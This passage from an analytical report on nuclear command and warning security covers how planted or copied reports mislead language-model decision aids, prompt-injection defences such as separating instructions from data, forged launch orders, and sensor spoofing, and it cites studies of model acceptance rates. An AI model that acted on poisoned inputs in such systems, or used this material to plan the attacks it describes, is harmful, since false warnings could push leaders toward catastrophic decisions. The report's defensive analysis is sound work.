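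Copying of this kind is common in ordinary news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales found in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) that at least 18.9 per cent of 200,000 English-language articles closely matched an article from another outlet. They then gave four models false claims about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. The table shows how often each model accepted them.

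| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports | Three differently worded reports, with a note that they are rewrites of one story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 36% |

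The notes had little effect on the two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4. When a note identified the reports as copies, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, but it still accepted about a third if the reports were worded differently. Passing a report through several summaries also rewords it.

The models accepted true claims about the invented people at almost the same rates, because they had no other knowledge of them. A decision aid asked about a secret movement of warheads would likewise have little other evidence to weigh, unless the store also held satellite images or intercepted messages.

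A language model may recognise that several reports share an origin and still give them too much weight. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models checking medical claims gave too much credit to several publications from one clinical trial, even though they could identify the connection when asked. Consulting several AI assistants is also a weak check. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a type of model, a set of documents or a tool may provide much less information than three independent ones.

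### When people distrust the machine

A planted report can do little harm if officials don't believe the model's summary of it. In a tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command, Wehsener and colleagues (Institute for Security and Technology, 2023) asked AI researchers and policy specialists to act as national security advisers in a crisis between four fictional countries. The players trusted advice from human sources more than advice from machines. They often asked how they could be sure that nobody had poisoned the data, particularly when one system combined several streams. Some were willing to leave the AI running during the crisis to measure its accuracy, but not to rely on it.

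The AI researchers questioned whether the fictional tools were realistic, while the policy specialists distrusted them mainly because they were hard to understand, so the distrust didn't depend on the systems' quality. Wehsener and colleagues didn't measure the gap in trust between human and machine advice, and they thought familiarity might narrow it. The study came out three months after ChatGPT's release, so officials who now use such tools every day may be more trusting.

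Preferring human advice also gives less protection than it seems to. Some players warned that people overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence, and a trusted adviser may be repeating a decision aid's output.

An attacker can also do harm by making staff distrust the aid. They could plant several false reports that staff are bound to discover, so that officers discount the aid's next warning, which may be true. Falsely claiming to have poisoned the archive might have a similar effect, at no technical risk. Wehsener and colleagues call this benefit to the attacker the "liar's dividend", and their players recognised that a discredited system might be ignored when it was right.

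Staff can limit the damage by judging the reports behind a warning rather than the reputation of the tool that found them. If an intercepted message supports the warning, an officer can check it with the unit that intercepted it. Players also suggested returning to the last data they trusted, but they weren't sure this would be technically possible. It would require dated copies of the data store that an intruder couldn't alter.

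### Defences for a decision aid

*Source tracking* means recording where each document came from and which earlier documents it relies on. The aid can then show that four reports lead back to one unnamed resident. Software can look for copies when the record is incomplete, but Metales and colleagues found that matching the text caught 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints and none of the articles that three language models had rewritten. A check that compared names and other details did much better on the rewrites, though it recognised only 17 per cent of ordinary articles derived from the same source. With both checks, showing phi4 only one report per chain of copies cut its acceptance of copied lies from about 60 per cent to 9 per cent. When the rewrites included invented details, it still accepted 34 per cent. Separate sources that agree to tell the same lie remain an unsolved problem.

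Telling a language model to count each source once can make its estimates less accurate. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested this instruction with two sources that each made three reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it almost perfectly, but their estimates became less accurate when a source's three reports contained independent errors, because the models ignored the new evidence in the later reports. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate in that case, but more accurate when the later reports only repeated the first. Three readings from one radar may deserve more weight than one reading, unlike three articles based on one rumour. The record therefore has to show how reports are related as well as who sent them.

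*Separating instructions from data* is the main structural defence against prompt injection. In a design called CaMeL, one model plans the task from the user's request alone, and another reads the untrusted documents but can't change the plan. The separation makes the system less capable. When *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applied it to teams of AI agents doing industrial tasks, the success rate without any attack fell from 88 to about 68 per cent with Claude Fable 5, and from 88 to about 80 per cent with GPT-5.5. The design also doesn't stop false statements that contain no instructions, such as the story about the lorries. Filters that judge only the wording are little help against these, because attackers write poisoned documents to be fluent, relevant and plausible (*RAGSentinel*, 2026).

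Independent analysts can catch false statements that the software accepts, as long as they don't start from its summary. One analyst could write an assessment from the original reports before seeing the aid's answer, and a second could then investigate any disagreement. The technical specialists in the 2023 exercise preferred to treat an AI system's output as an idea that people still had to verify.

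Analysts also need access to the original reports. A link beside each statement is of little use to an officer who lacks clearance to open the report or can't read its language, so a centre would need translators and someone with full access on every shift. Checking a disputed report may take hours, which is feasible while a crisis develops over days but not in the 15 to 30 minutes after a missile launch. This is a good reason to keep such an aid out of the warning conferences.

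## Forged launch orders and message authentication

Planted reports and false sensor data mislead the leaders who give orders. An adversary might instead try to bypass the leaders and send an order directly to the forces. In the United States, this would mean forging an emergency action message. Cortino and Murphy note that both the command centre in the Pentagon and Strategic Command's operations centre in Omaha can send these messages to missile silos, bombers and submarines.

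### What a launch order must prove

A Strategic Command instruction of June 2020 outlines how crews process a launch order. The Nautilus Institute obtained the document under the Freedom of Information Act, and Hayes (2026) examines it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. Before releasing a weapon, crews must receive, decode, validate, authenticate and verify the message, and operate the weapon's electronic lock if it has one.

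The instruction requires a "valid" message. In principle, recipients must be able to verify four things about an order. It must come from someone with the authority to give it. It must arrive unaltered, because a changed target would turn a genuine order into a false one. It must be current, or an adversary could record a genuine message and resend it later, much as Stuxnet replayed old pressure readings. And it must be meant for the forces that receive it, so that a crew doesn't act on another unit's order.

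Civilian computer systems can prove most of this with a short calculation. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender's computer combines the key with the message to produce a check value, then sends both the message and the value. The receiver's computer repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the result differs. Someone without the key can only guess the value. A 128-bit value has 2¹²⁸ possibilities, so a billion guesses a second for a hundred years would have about a 1-in-10²⁰ chance of success. If the message also includes the time and the recipient's name, the receiver can reject old or misdirected orders.

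A digital signature uses two keys rather than one shared key. The sender signs with a private key, and receivers check the signature with a public key that can't create signatures. Unlike a stolen shared key, a copied public key therefore doesn't let an attacker forge messages.

The government doesn't publish the methods that protect emergency action messages. Crews check the messages against sealed codes, which suggests that senders and crews hold secrets distributed in advance.

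### Four separate checks

Launching a nuclear weapon takes more than the president's "nuclear codes", though popular accounts often suggest otherwise. The president uses these codes to prove his or her identity to the command centre, whose staff then send the forces a separate message with its own authentication. Two people must act together on that message, and most weapons also have an electronic lock called a permissive action link.

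| Check | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The president's identification codes | The person giving the order is the president | A false warning that persuaded the president to give it |
| Message authentication | The order comes from an authorised command post and nobody has altered it | A command post that was itself deceived, or a stolen key |
| Two-person control | No one person can carry out the step alone | A false message that deceives both people |
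| Electronic lock | Whoever operates the weapon has the separate code | A code in the wrong hands |

An intruder who could transmit on a military radio frequency would still need valid authentication. A thief with the president's card would still have to convince the officers on the emergency conference call. But if one computer held both the authentication keys and the lock codes, an intruder who broke into it might defeat both the authentication check and the locks.

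None of the four shows that an order is wise. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) distinguishes integrity of command, meaning that forces act only on genuine orders, from soundness of command, meaning that someone checks the order itself. Cryptography can help only with integrity. Soundness requires a second decision-maker or subordinates who can refuse, and Torges notes that leaders often resist such limits on their power. Jacobson (2018) reported in *Q&A* that no US Cabinet member can curb the president's authority to order a nuclear strike. Military personnel may refuse a clearly unlawful order, but a missile crew has little information for judging whether an order is lawful.

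### Why forging an order is harder than blocking one

A forger has to satisfy every check that the receiving crew applies, but an attacker who only wants to block an order doesn't need any secrets. Radio noise, a cut cable or a crashed server can stop a message that the attacker couldn't read or imitate.

If an intruder alters a genuine order in transit, the authentication check fails and the crew rejects the order. This prevents a false launch, but leaves the crew without a valid order until an intact copy arrives.

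In their 2018 study, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer list the risk of an illicit launch order sent through a compromised command system. They call it "perhaps less credible" than a combined cyber and physical attack that leads to the theft or unauthorised use of a weapon.

The United States sends each launch order by several routes, so an attacker who wants to block it must stop every copy. A forger might need only one route, if crews accept an order that arrives by that route alone.

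### Blair's account of a naval transmitter

The best-known report of such a weakness comes from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and later critic of American nuclear policy. In *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*, a New York Times article reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat (2017), Blair (2017) wrote that the Pentagon discovered a serious firewall problem in the mid-1990s that could have let outside hackers control a radio transmitter in Maine. The transmitter sent launch orders to ballistic missile submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy then reportedly changed its procedures so that submarine crews would not accept an unexpected launch order without verifying it through a second source.

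Blair learned of this from interviews with military officials, whom he didn't name, and published it about twenty years after the event. There is no known official confirmation. He was well placed to hear such things, since he served in Minuteman missile crews from 1972 to 1974 and, according to Jacobson, had written a highly classified analysis of nuclear command systems at Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. In the same article, he argued for taking American and Russian missiles off high alert, and the story supported his case.

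Even if the account is accurate, it describes a weakness, not an intrusion. It also leaves out whether someone in control of the transmitter could have produced a message that passed authentication, which is the most important fact for judging the danger. If not, a hacker could have silenced the transmitter or sent messages that crews would reject. The Navy's drastic remedy suggests that officials weren't sure authentication alone would be enough, but they may just have been cautious.

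Later warnings don't fill this gap. In a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Andrew Futter quotes a commission of Global Zero, an organisation that Blair co-founded. The commission asked whether hackers could cross air gaps and send launch orders to crews "or even to the weapons themselves", but did not report that this had happened.

Requiring a second source to verify an order makes forgery much harder, but it also makes a genuine order easier to block. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an order travels by four independent routes. An attacker has a 1 per cent chance of inserting a convincing forgery on any one route and a 20 per cent chance of blocking that route.

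| Rule for crews | Chance that a forgery succeeds | Chance that blocking succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an order from one route | 3.9% | 0.16% |
| Require the same order from two routes | 0.06% | 2.7% |

Requiring two routes makes a successful forgery about 67 times less likely and a successful blocking attack 17 times more likely. The Navy's reported rule limits the added risk of blocking because it applies to an order that comes "out of the blue". Crews who already know a war has begun might not need the same confirmation. However, an adversary could wait to send a forgery until a crisis, when the rule would give less protection.

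### Genuine orders that don't arrive

An attacker who blocked a launch order could strike first and escape retaliation. Blocking a cancellation could prevent leaders from stopping an attack, because bomber crews who had received a valid order might never learn that the president had cancelled it. A cancellation needs authentication as strong as the original order's, or an adversary could forge one to call off a genuine retaliation.

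Contact can fail without an attacker, as it did with 50 missiles in 2010. Strategic Command therefore requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid message and complete all the necessary steps in time. According to Hayes, flight tests should begin with an exercise message where feasible, so that they test communications as well as the missile. The instruction also sets grades for the radio link between launch-control aircraft and missile silos over the previous 12 months, with connectivity of 99 per cent fully satisfactory and anything below 96 per cent unacceptable. The government keeps the results secret.

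Hayes argues that these methods may still give commanders false confidence. The main calculation of whether a weapon would reach its target assumes that a valid order has been issued and the crew has authenticated it. Planners keep the probability of that as a separate figure and don't include it in the calculation. Hayes also thinks that testing communications under cyberattack would require measures that the instruction doesn't contain. In 2019 General John Hyten, then the head of Strategic Command, told Congress that he had not lost contact with the nuclear forces once in 27 months, but that he couldn't really explain why. His record is good evidence that the system is reliable in peacetime, but it is much weaker evidence of how the system would work under attack.

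The probability that Strategic Command asks for also covers only the "always" half of the always/never requirement, because it measures how often crews carry out genuine orders and not how often they reject false ones. The services could test both halves by including altered and out-of-date messages in exercises.

### What AI changes

AI can imitate a voice well enough to deceive someone who knows it. This is a problem for nuclear command, which relies on voice calls to confirm warnings and advise the president. An attacker with a cloned voice might falsely confirm a radar track or pose as a trusted general and give the president bad advice. Hoax calls between governments exploit the same weakness.

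An impostor who clones the president's voice still can't calculate a check value or digital signature without the key. If a crew requires valid authentication, even a perfect imitation of the president reading out a launch order won't be enough. The impostor would have to persuade someone to reveal a code, send a message on the impostor's behalf or skip a check. Staff can counter this by hanging up and calling back on a line they already trust, and by asking for a code that the real person would have. They also need an established rule that no rank or emergency excuses anyone from the check, which is just as important because an impostor is likely to claim both.

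AI can also help an intruder find software flaws, and a flaw in the computer that holds a signing key may let the intruder steal the key without breaking the cryptography. Defenders can keep keys in separate hardware that signs messages but never reveals the key. An intruder might still make that hardware sign a false order, so a person should have to approve each signature.

Cortino and Murphy expect AI to threaten orders mainly through disruption that causes confusion and slows reactions. This is consistent with orders being easier to block than to forge.

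The effect of a successful forgery would also depend on how many people remain in the chain of command. Torges, who writes mostly about conventional forces, argues that replacing soldiers with perfectly obedient machines would let a corrupted order spread without resistance. Two officers in a missile silo would act more slowly than machines, but they might question an order that arrived when there was no sign of a crisis. Torges recommends limiting how much of a force any one command post can reach, so that a single compromise can't subvert the whole force.

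### The cryptographic findings of late 2026

Authentication can be no stronger than the mathematics it relies on. In November and December 2026, AI companies disclosed two sets of findings about that mathematics.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results from an internal version of its Claude model. Lattice cryptography is a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Two US standards rely on it: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. One paper describes a new quantum attack on the type of lattice behind both standards. The other three support the security of lattice-based systems, according to Martin (2026) in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, a report for the news site The Record.

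Larger keys would add much less protection against the new attack than expected, because the number of steps it takes grows quasi-polynomially with the size of the problem, n. Cryptographers previously thought that the number of steps needed to break these systems grew exponentially. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling n from 128 to 256 raises the number of steps from 2¹²⁸ to 2²⁵⁶. If the number of steps is n raised to the power log₂n, a simple quasi-polynomial example, the same doubling raises it only from 2⁴⁹ to 2⁶⁴.

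ML-KEM and ML-DSA remain unbroken, and the attack is useless against the standards in their current form. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that it needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. Martin reports a cost of well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against even the lowest security levels, on a large quantum computer that nobody has built. The panel expects the attack to improve, but whether improvements could threaten the standards is an open question. The panel recommends using the standards' highest practical security levels, combining methods that rely on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a broken method quickly.

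The other findings, which are still secret, concern methods already in use. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptographic systems, but the three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA nevertheless urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods, which are designed to resist quantum computers. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to find and remove several methods but doesn't describe any of them as broken, so the list doesn't reveal what the companies found.

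Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was valid, new and separate from Anthropic's lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief technology officer, who declined to identify the affected methods. Also on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch to them. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics underlying the affected methods, so a software patch can't remove them. The post-quantum standards rely on different principles and don't share these flaws.

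### Whether the findings affect nuclear messages

No public evidence connects either set of findings to nuclear messages. None of the statements mentions emergency action messages, and the government hasn't disclosed which methods protect them. The NSA's advice covers national security systems, which include military command and control, but Matishak and Martin point out that the methods the NSA wants removed were never approved for those systems.

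If emergency action messages rely on secrets given to the sender and receiver in advance, a weakness in the public-key methods that protect websites wouldn't necessarily help someone forge a message. The supporting systems may be more exposed to such a weakness. If an attacker could forge a supplier's digital signature, a program that relies on that signature to check updates would accept a tampered one, which could then change how a terminal handles messages.

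The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. That threatens old secrets, such as war plans, but an adversary who learns to forge signatures in 2035 can forge launch orders only from then on. Operators therefore have until the first forgery becomes possible to replace the old authentication method everywhere.

Changing the cryptography may be hard in nuclear command, where satellites and radios stay in service for decades. The NSA warns that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could mean costly hardware replacement later. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that operators of national security systems face a 1 January deadline in the agency's transition plan. Modernising NC3 gives the Pentagon a chance to install replaceable cryptography from the start. But during the changeover,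 a receiver that accepts either the old method or the new one is only as safe against forgery as the weaker of the two. Requiring both would close that gap, but a fault in either could then block a genuine order.

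## Telling malfunction, spoofing and attack apart

Authentication can show that a warning came from a genuine radar site, but not that the radar detected a missile. When an alarm appears, staff must work out whether it was caused by a malfunction, by someone faking a signal or altering the data, or by a real attack. They may have only minutes, and more than one explanation can be true at once.

The fullest public description of how American staff approach this problem is an instruction that Strategic Command issued in September 2011. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a redacted copy that the Nautilus Institute obtained in 2018. He notes that a newer instruction may have replaced it, and some of the equipment it describes has gone out of service. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the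 Space Force has retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites. But the framework lasted at least until December 2022, when a U.S. Space Force directive (2022) still placed missile warning within the same integrated system.

### Detection, discrimination and notification

The instruction divides warning into three tasks. *Detection* means picking out a missile launch or nuclear explosion from background such as aurora, solar glare and known satellites. *Discrimination* means working out which of these events threaten the United States, its forces or its allies, using features such as location and direction. *Notification* means sending the results to command centres by computer and voice. Strategic Command acknowledged that it could adjust the balance between performing these tasks well and producing false reports, but could never eliminate such reports.

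Discrimination is designed to sort dangerous launches from harmless ones, such as space launches. It offers little protection against a well-made fake, because a spoofer who wanted to cause a false alarm would choose a threatening location and direction for the fake launch.

The main protection is dual phenomenology, which works only where both satellites and radars cover the area. The command rates each sensor type's coverage of a threat area as green at 75 per cent or more, yellow from 25 per cent to below 75 per cent, and red below 25 per cent. A real missile from an area with poor radar coverage could therefore go unconfirmed for some time. The instruction also calls for "stereo" coverage in some regions, meaning that two satellites can detect the same launch from different angles. This helps locate the missile, but both satellites measure heat, so a false heat source might register as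 a launch on both.

Sensors send each report twice, by a fast route and by a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. Software at the receiving centre deletes the second copy so that staff don't count one launch twice or mistake the repeat for confirmation. This simple defence doesn't help if two apparently separate reports share a hidden source.

### Strategic and theatre warning

Strategic warning is for national leaders and covers attacks that might lead them to use nuclear weapons. Theatre warning is for forces in a region, such as those in South Korea or the Gulf, and covers shorter-range missiles that may land within minutes. Theatre commanders follow a policy of "assured" warning, which means they put speed first and accept more false reports. They can tolerate more false reports than national leaders can, because soldiers who take shelter for nothing lose only a few minutes,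 while a president who believes a false strategic warning might start a nuclear war.

In theatre warning, the unit that detects a launch opens a voice conference, reports what it has seen and asks each participant to acknowledge. If someone fails to answer, the unit continues with the others and normally tries to reach the missing participant on another line. The Missile Warning Center then uses all the information it has to judge whether the report is real, and gives a summary.

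In peacetime an operator must take two actions to release a warning message, such as pressing the release button twice. This prevents accidental releases but not deception, because the same person can take both actions while looking at the same false data. In a crisis or war, the site commander may allow release with a single action, which removes the safeguard when a mistaken message could do the most harm.

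A unit that has released a false report must immediately send a cancellation and announce it by voice. If its equipment keeps producing errors, the unit can disconnect it from the network until someone fixes the fault. These steps limit how far an error spreads, but only after somebody has recognised it. Cancelling a warning needs strong authentication, just as cancelling a launch order does.

Theatre and strategic warning are formally separate but share satellites and a main ground station. According to the U.S. Space Force, one of its units, Delta 4, also prepares crews for both. Hayes fears that a regional error could reach the global system within seconds or minutes, but he infers this from the instruction and doesn't describe a case of it happening. His criticism of the instruction's language is stronger, because the instruction repeatedly demands "unambiguous" information while also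 containing procedures for false, duplicated and misclassified reports.

### How much two alarms prove

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why a second sensor is so valuable and how an adversary could remove that value. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 10,000. Each of two sensors detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm when there is no attack. In 10 million such situations, there would be 1,000 attacks. One sensor would detect 990 of them but would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. When that sensor raises an alarm, the chance of an attack is therefore about 9 per cent.

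If the sensors' errors are independent, both will give a false alarm only about ten times in the 10 million situations, and both will detect 980 of the 1,000 attacks. When both give an alarm, the chance of an attack is therefore 99 per cent.

Now add a 1-in-10,000 chance that, when there is no attack, someone carries out a spoof that deceives both sensors. That produces about 1,000 more false double alarms, and the chance of a real attack falls to 49 per cent. As a formula:

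P(attack, given two alarms) ≈ pd² / [pd² + (1 − p)(f² + s)]

Here p is the prior chance of attack, d the chance that a sensor detects an attack, f the chance of an independent false alarm, and s the chance of a spoof that deceives both sensors.

| What staff see | Cases with an attack | Cases without an attack | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm from one sensor, with no information from the other | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
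| Alarms from both, with independent errors | 980 | 10 | 99% |
| Alarms from both, when a spoof could deceive both | 980 | 1,010 | 49% |
| An alarm from one, while the other works normally and detects nothing | 10 | 9,989 | 0.1% |

The spoof has such a large effect because its probability, 1 in 10,000, is 100 times that of two errors coinciding by chance, which is one in a million. Better sensors would hardly help, because even if they never gave a false alarm by accident, the chance of attack after two alarms would still be only about 50 per cent.

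A third sensor would help only if the spoofer couldn't deceive it. If it were as accurate as the others and its errors were independent of theirs, it would raise the figure to 99.9 per cent when all three gave an alarm. If the same spoof deceived all three, the figure would stay at 49 per cent. Redundancy protects against independent faults, but a shared processor, data source or adversary can defeat it. A shared processor with a 1-in-10,000 chance of generating both alarms by itself would have the same effect as the spoof.

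Nobody can measure the real chance of a spoof because there is no public record of successful ones. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, which applies this reasoning to American nuclear warning, cautions that such probabilities may be "fuzzy" because they rest on little evidence. If the chance of the spoof in the example were one in a million, two alarms would imply a 98 per cent chance of attack. A warning centre therefore shouldn't display a figure such as 99 per cent without showing the assumptions about shared causes behind it.

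### False alarms with a shared cause

Planners have known about this problem for decades. *NC3 is there a ghost in the machine* (2018) summarises a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary. Carter thought it very unlikely that redundant sensors would give false reports at the same time unless they shared a failure mode.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives a rare count of American alarms. In 1979 staff held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor data and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms in 1979 and the first half of 1980 each led to a more serious threat assessment conference. Two began with real objects, one a falling rocket body and the other a missile from a Soviet training launch that produced an unusual prediction of where it might land. The other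 two began with false data inside the warning system, and none of the four involved hostile interference.

On 9 November 1979, a data error put a simulated attack on NORAD's live display. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that it didn't look like a local glitch because the warning appeared at several command centres. But those centres were receiving copies of the same false data, so their agreement was not independent evidence of an attack.

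The sensors gave better evidence than NORAD's display. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House file, includes an explanation by the defence secretary, Harold Brown. Staff at other command centres had a direct feed from some of the sensors and noticed inconsistencies within 60 seconds. The satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and the radars detected none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on the display. Brown wrote that officials correctly dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes.

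The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, gives a less reassuring account in a headline stating that NORAD concluded eight minutes into the alarm that an attack was under way. Brown was defending the system's performance in his memorandum, so his version doesn't settle the matter. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off during the alarm, but the president was not aboard.

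On 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Staff rang NORAD, whose display showed no missiles. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) traces the error to a small computer that prepared NORAD's messages for other command centres. It should have sent zeros when there were no missiles, but it randomly changed some of the zeros to twos.

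Hart and Goldwater found that staff had dismissed the alarm within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the reported missiles followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. A competent spoofer would try to remove the last two clues by faking a plausible attack and sending the same data to every command post. To remove the first, the spoofer would also have to insert false data at the sensors or on their direct feeds.

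NORAD later added a display of what it was sending to other centres and removed the missile count from its routine test message. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data under most conditions before alerting the crews. These changes protect against a repeat of the fault and make some kinds of tampering easier to notice.

The same risk could return if AI combines the sensors' data, as Saltini and colleagues expect, because all the data would pass through one program. Adding satellites doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. GAO (2026) describes plans for at least 300 to 500 low-orbit satellites to detect and track missiles. If many of them ran the same software, one flaw could affect them all.

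### What each kind of evidence can establish

The table lists evidence that staff could use after an alarm. The times are rough estimates, based partly on the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't settle | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Whether the alarm arose at the sensor or in later processing | Whether a signal at the sensor is genuine | Under a minute with a direct feed |
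| Equipment status | Whether a known fault or outage is present | Whether a hidden fault or skilled intruder is present | Seconds for an outage; up to months for its cause |
| A second type of sensor | Whether another physical effect supports the alarm | Whether one adversary has deceived both sensors | Minutes, until the missile enters the radar's view |
| Nuclear explosions | That somebody has used a nuclear weapon | Whether more weapons are coming | Until the first warhead explodes |
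| Political context | Whether an attack is plausible | Whether a crisis has led to an attack or a spoof | Some is known beforehand; new checks may take hours |
| Search for an intruder | Whether someone has tampered with the network | Whether a real attack is also under way | Days to months |

*Raw data* is usually the best place to start because it quickly narrows the explanations. If the display shows missiles but the sensors show nothing, the likely cause is a fault or tampering between the two. If the sensors also show missiles, the staff can rule out most processing errors but not a fake signal. This check works only if the direct feed is genuine, since an intruder could replay old readings on it, as Stuxnet did at Natanz.

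A sensor's failure to detect a weapon is good evidence against an attack only if the sensor could have detected that weapon. GAO notes that current space-based systems don't easily detect or track hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre at very high speed. In the example, a working sensor that detected nothing reduced the chance of attack to 0.1 per cent. If that sensor could detect only half of such weapons, the chance would be nearly 5 per cent. Anything that blocks the sensor's view has the same effect.

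*Equipment status* is harder to interpret, because attackers may disable sensors. *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks"* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites Bruce Blair, the former missile officer who reported the transmitter weakness in Maine. Blair wrote that NORAD was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor outage in a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. Treating outages this way makes sense only if they are much more common during attacks than at other times. A burst pipe or failed update can also disable a sensor in a crisis, and an adversary might cause an outage just to see how the defenders respond.

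*A second type of sensor* gives stronger evidence of an attack if its data arrive in the right order. Hart and Goldwater describe the expected sequence: satellites detect the launches first, coastal radars detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and northern radars detect intercontinental missiles several minutes later. A spoofer would have to match those times as well as the missiles' positions. But waiting for the radar data leaves leaders less time to act.

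A warning system can misinterpret a genuine signal from a natural object. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts how a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon in 1960 and reported a missile attack. Because the echoes were real, checking the raw data for tampering would not have revealed the mistake, and staff needed to know where the moon was to recognize it.

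*Nuclear explosions* would be the clearest sign of an attack. The United States has separate sensors to detect them, and the 2011 instruction requires an assessment of every explosion, even after staff have confirmed an attack. This evidence comes too late for a government that wants to respond before the warheads land. It also doesn't prove that every missile on the display is real, since an adversary could add false tracks to a genuine attack.

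*Political context* affects the prior chance of attack, which is the chance estimated before any sensor gives an alarm. If a crisis raised the prior chance in the example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, an alarm from one sensor would imply a 91 per cent chance of attack instead of 9 per cent. But a crisis may also make a spoof more likely. If the chance of a spoof that deceives both sensors also rose to 1 in 100, two alarms would still imply only about a 50 per cent chance of attack. Staff therefore can't determine from tension alone which explanation is right.

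NORAD's Cold War procedures gave political evidence great weight. According to the account Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD treated satellites, radar and strategic intelligence as three equal sources, and positive indications from any two were enough for high confidence. Intelligence about a crisis plus one faulty sensor could therefore have met the standard. The two indications might also have a common cause if the same adversary had planted a false intelligence report and spoofed the sensor.

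Cimbala (2022), in *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War*, argues that time pressure in a crisis increases the risk of both missing an attack and detecting one that isn't happening, because forces behave in unfamiliar ways. A network intrusion early in a crisis can add to the confusion. Past false-alarm rates come mostly from peacetime, so they may be a poor guide to how often false alarms will happen in a crisis.

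### Rejecting an alarm before anyone can explain it

In their model of accidental war, Barrett and colleagues assumed that resolving an ambiguous warning took one to six minutes on average, most likely 3.5. For launch on warning, they put the most likely American decision time at about 20 minutes against intercontinental missiles and just over three against submarine missiles. Ordinary checks might fit within the 20 minutes but take up all of the three. For Russia facing a submarine attack, the most likely decision time was practically zero. These figures are modelling assumptions and do not measure how leaders would behave.

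Finding the cause takes far longer. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that four months of investigation and testing had not reproduced the exact failure of November 1979. The investigators couldn't establish whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The error of June 1980 recurred three days later, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the source. Investigators blamed a chip, but the National Security Archive reports that it didn't fail again when tested.

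In both years, staff rejected the alarm without knowing what had caused it. They only had to show that real missiles would have produced evidence that was missing. This is much easier than proving a malfunction or finding an intruder, and it is the task to practise for. Requiring staff to identify the fault before dismissing an alarm would leave almost every serious alarm unresolved until after any missiles would have landed.

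### When an intrusion accompanies an attack

If staff find an intruder in the warning network during an alarm, the attack may still be real, because an enemy planning one also has reason to break into that network. The intruder could hide some of the missiles, delay messages or make officers distrust a true warning. An attacker may even want the defenders to discover the intrusion, so that they dismiss everything on their screens.

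In the example, with a spoof possible, two alarms occurred in 980 cases with an attack and 1,010 without one. Suppose every spoof involves an intrusion that staff can find, and so do half of the real attacks. Finding an intrusion would then narrow the cases to 490 attacks and 1,000 spoofs. The chance of attack would fall from 49 to 33 per cent, which is still far too high to ignore. If every real attack also involved such an intrusion, finding one would leave the chance at about 49 per cent.

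Knowing which data an intruder could have changed helps staff judge whether an alarm is real. If the intruder reached only the central processing hub, evidence that bypasses the hub can still confirm or contradict the alarm. Staff should not treat the hub's own output as evidence for or against an attack. But they may not know how far the intruder got, and finding out who the intruder works for may take even longer, especially if a third country wants to provoke a war.

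An alarm can be false even if investigators find no intruder. A spoofer who sends a false signal to a sensor may never enter the network, and a careful intruder may leave few traces.

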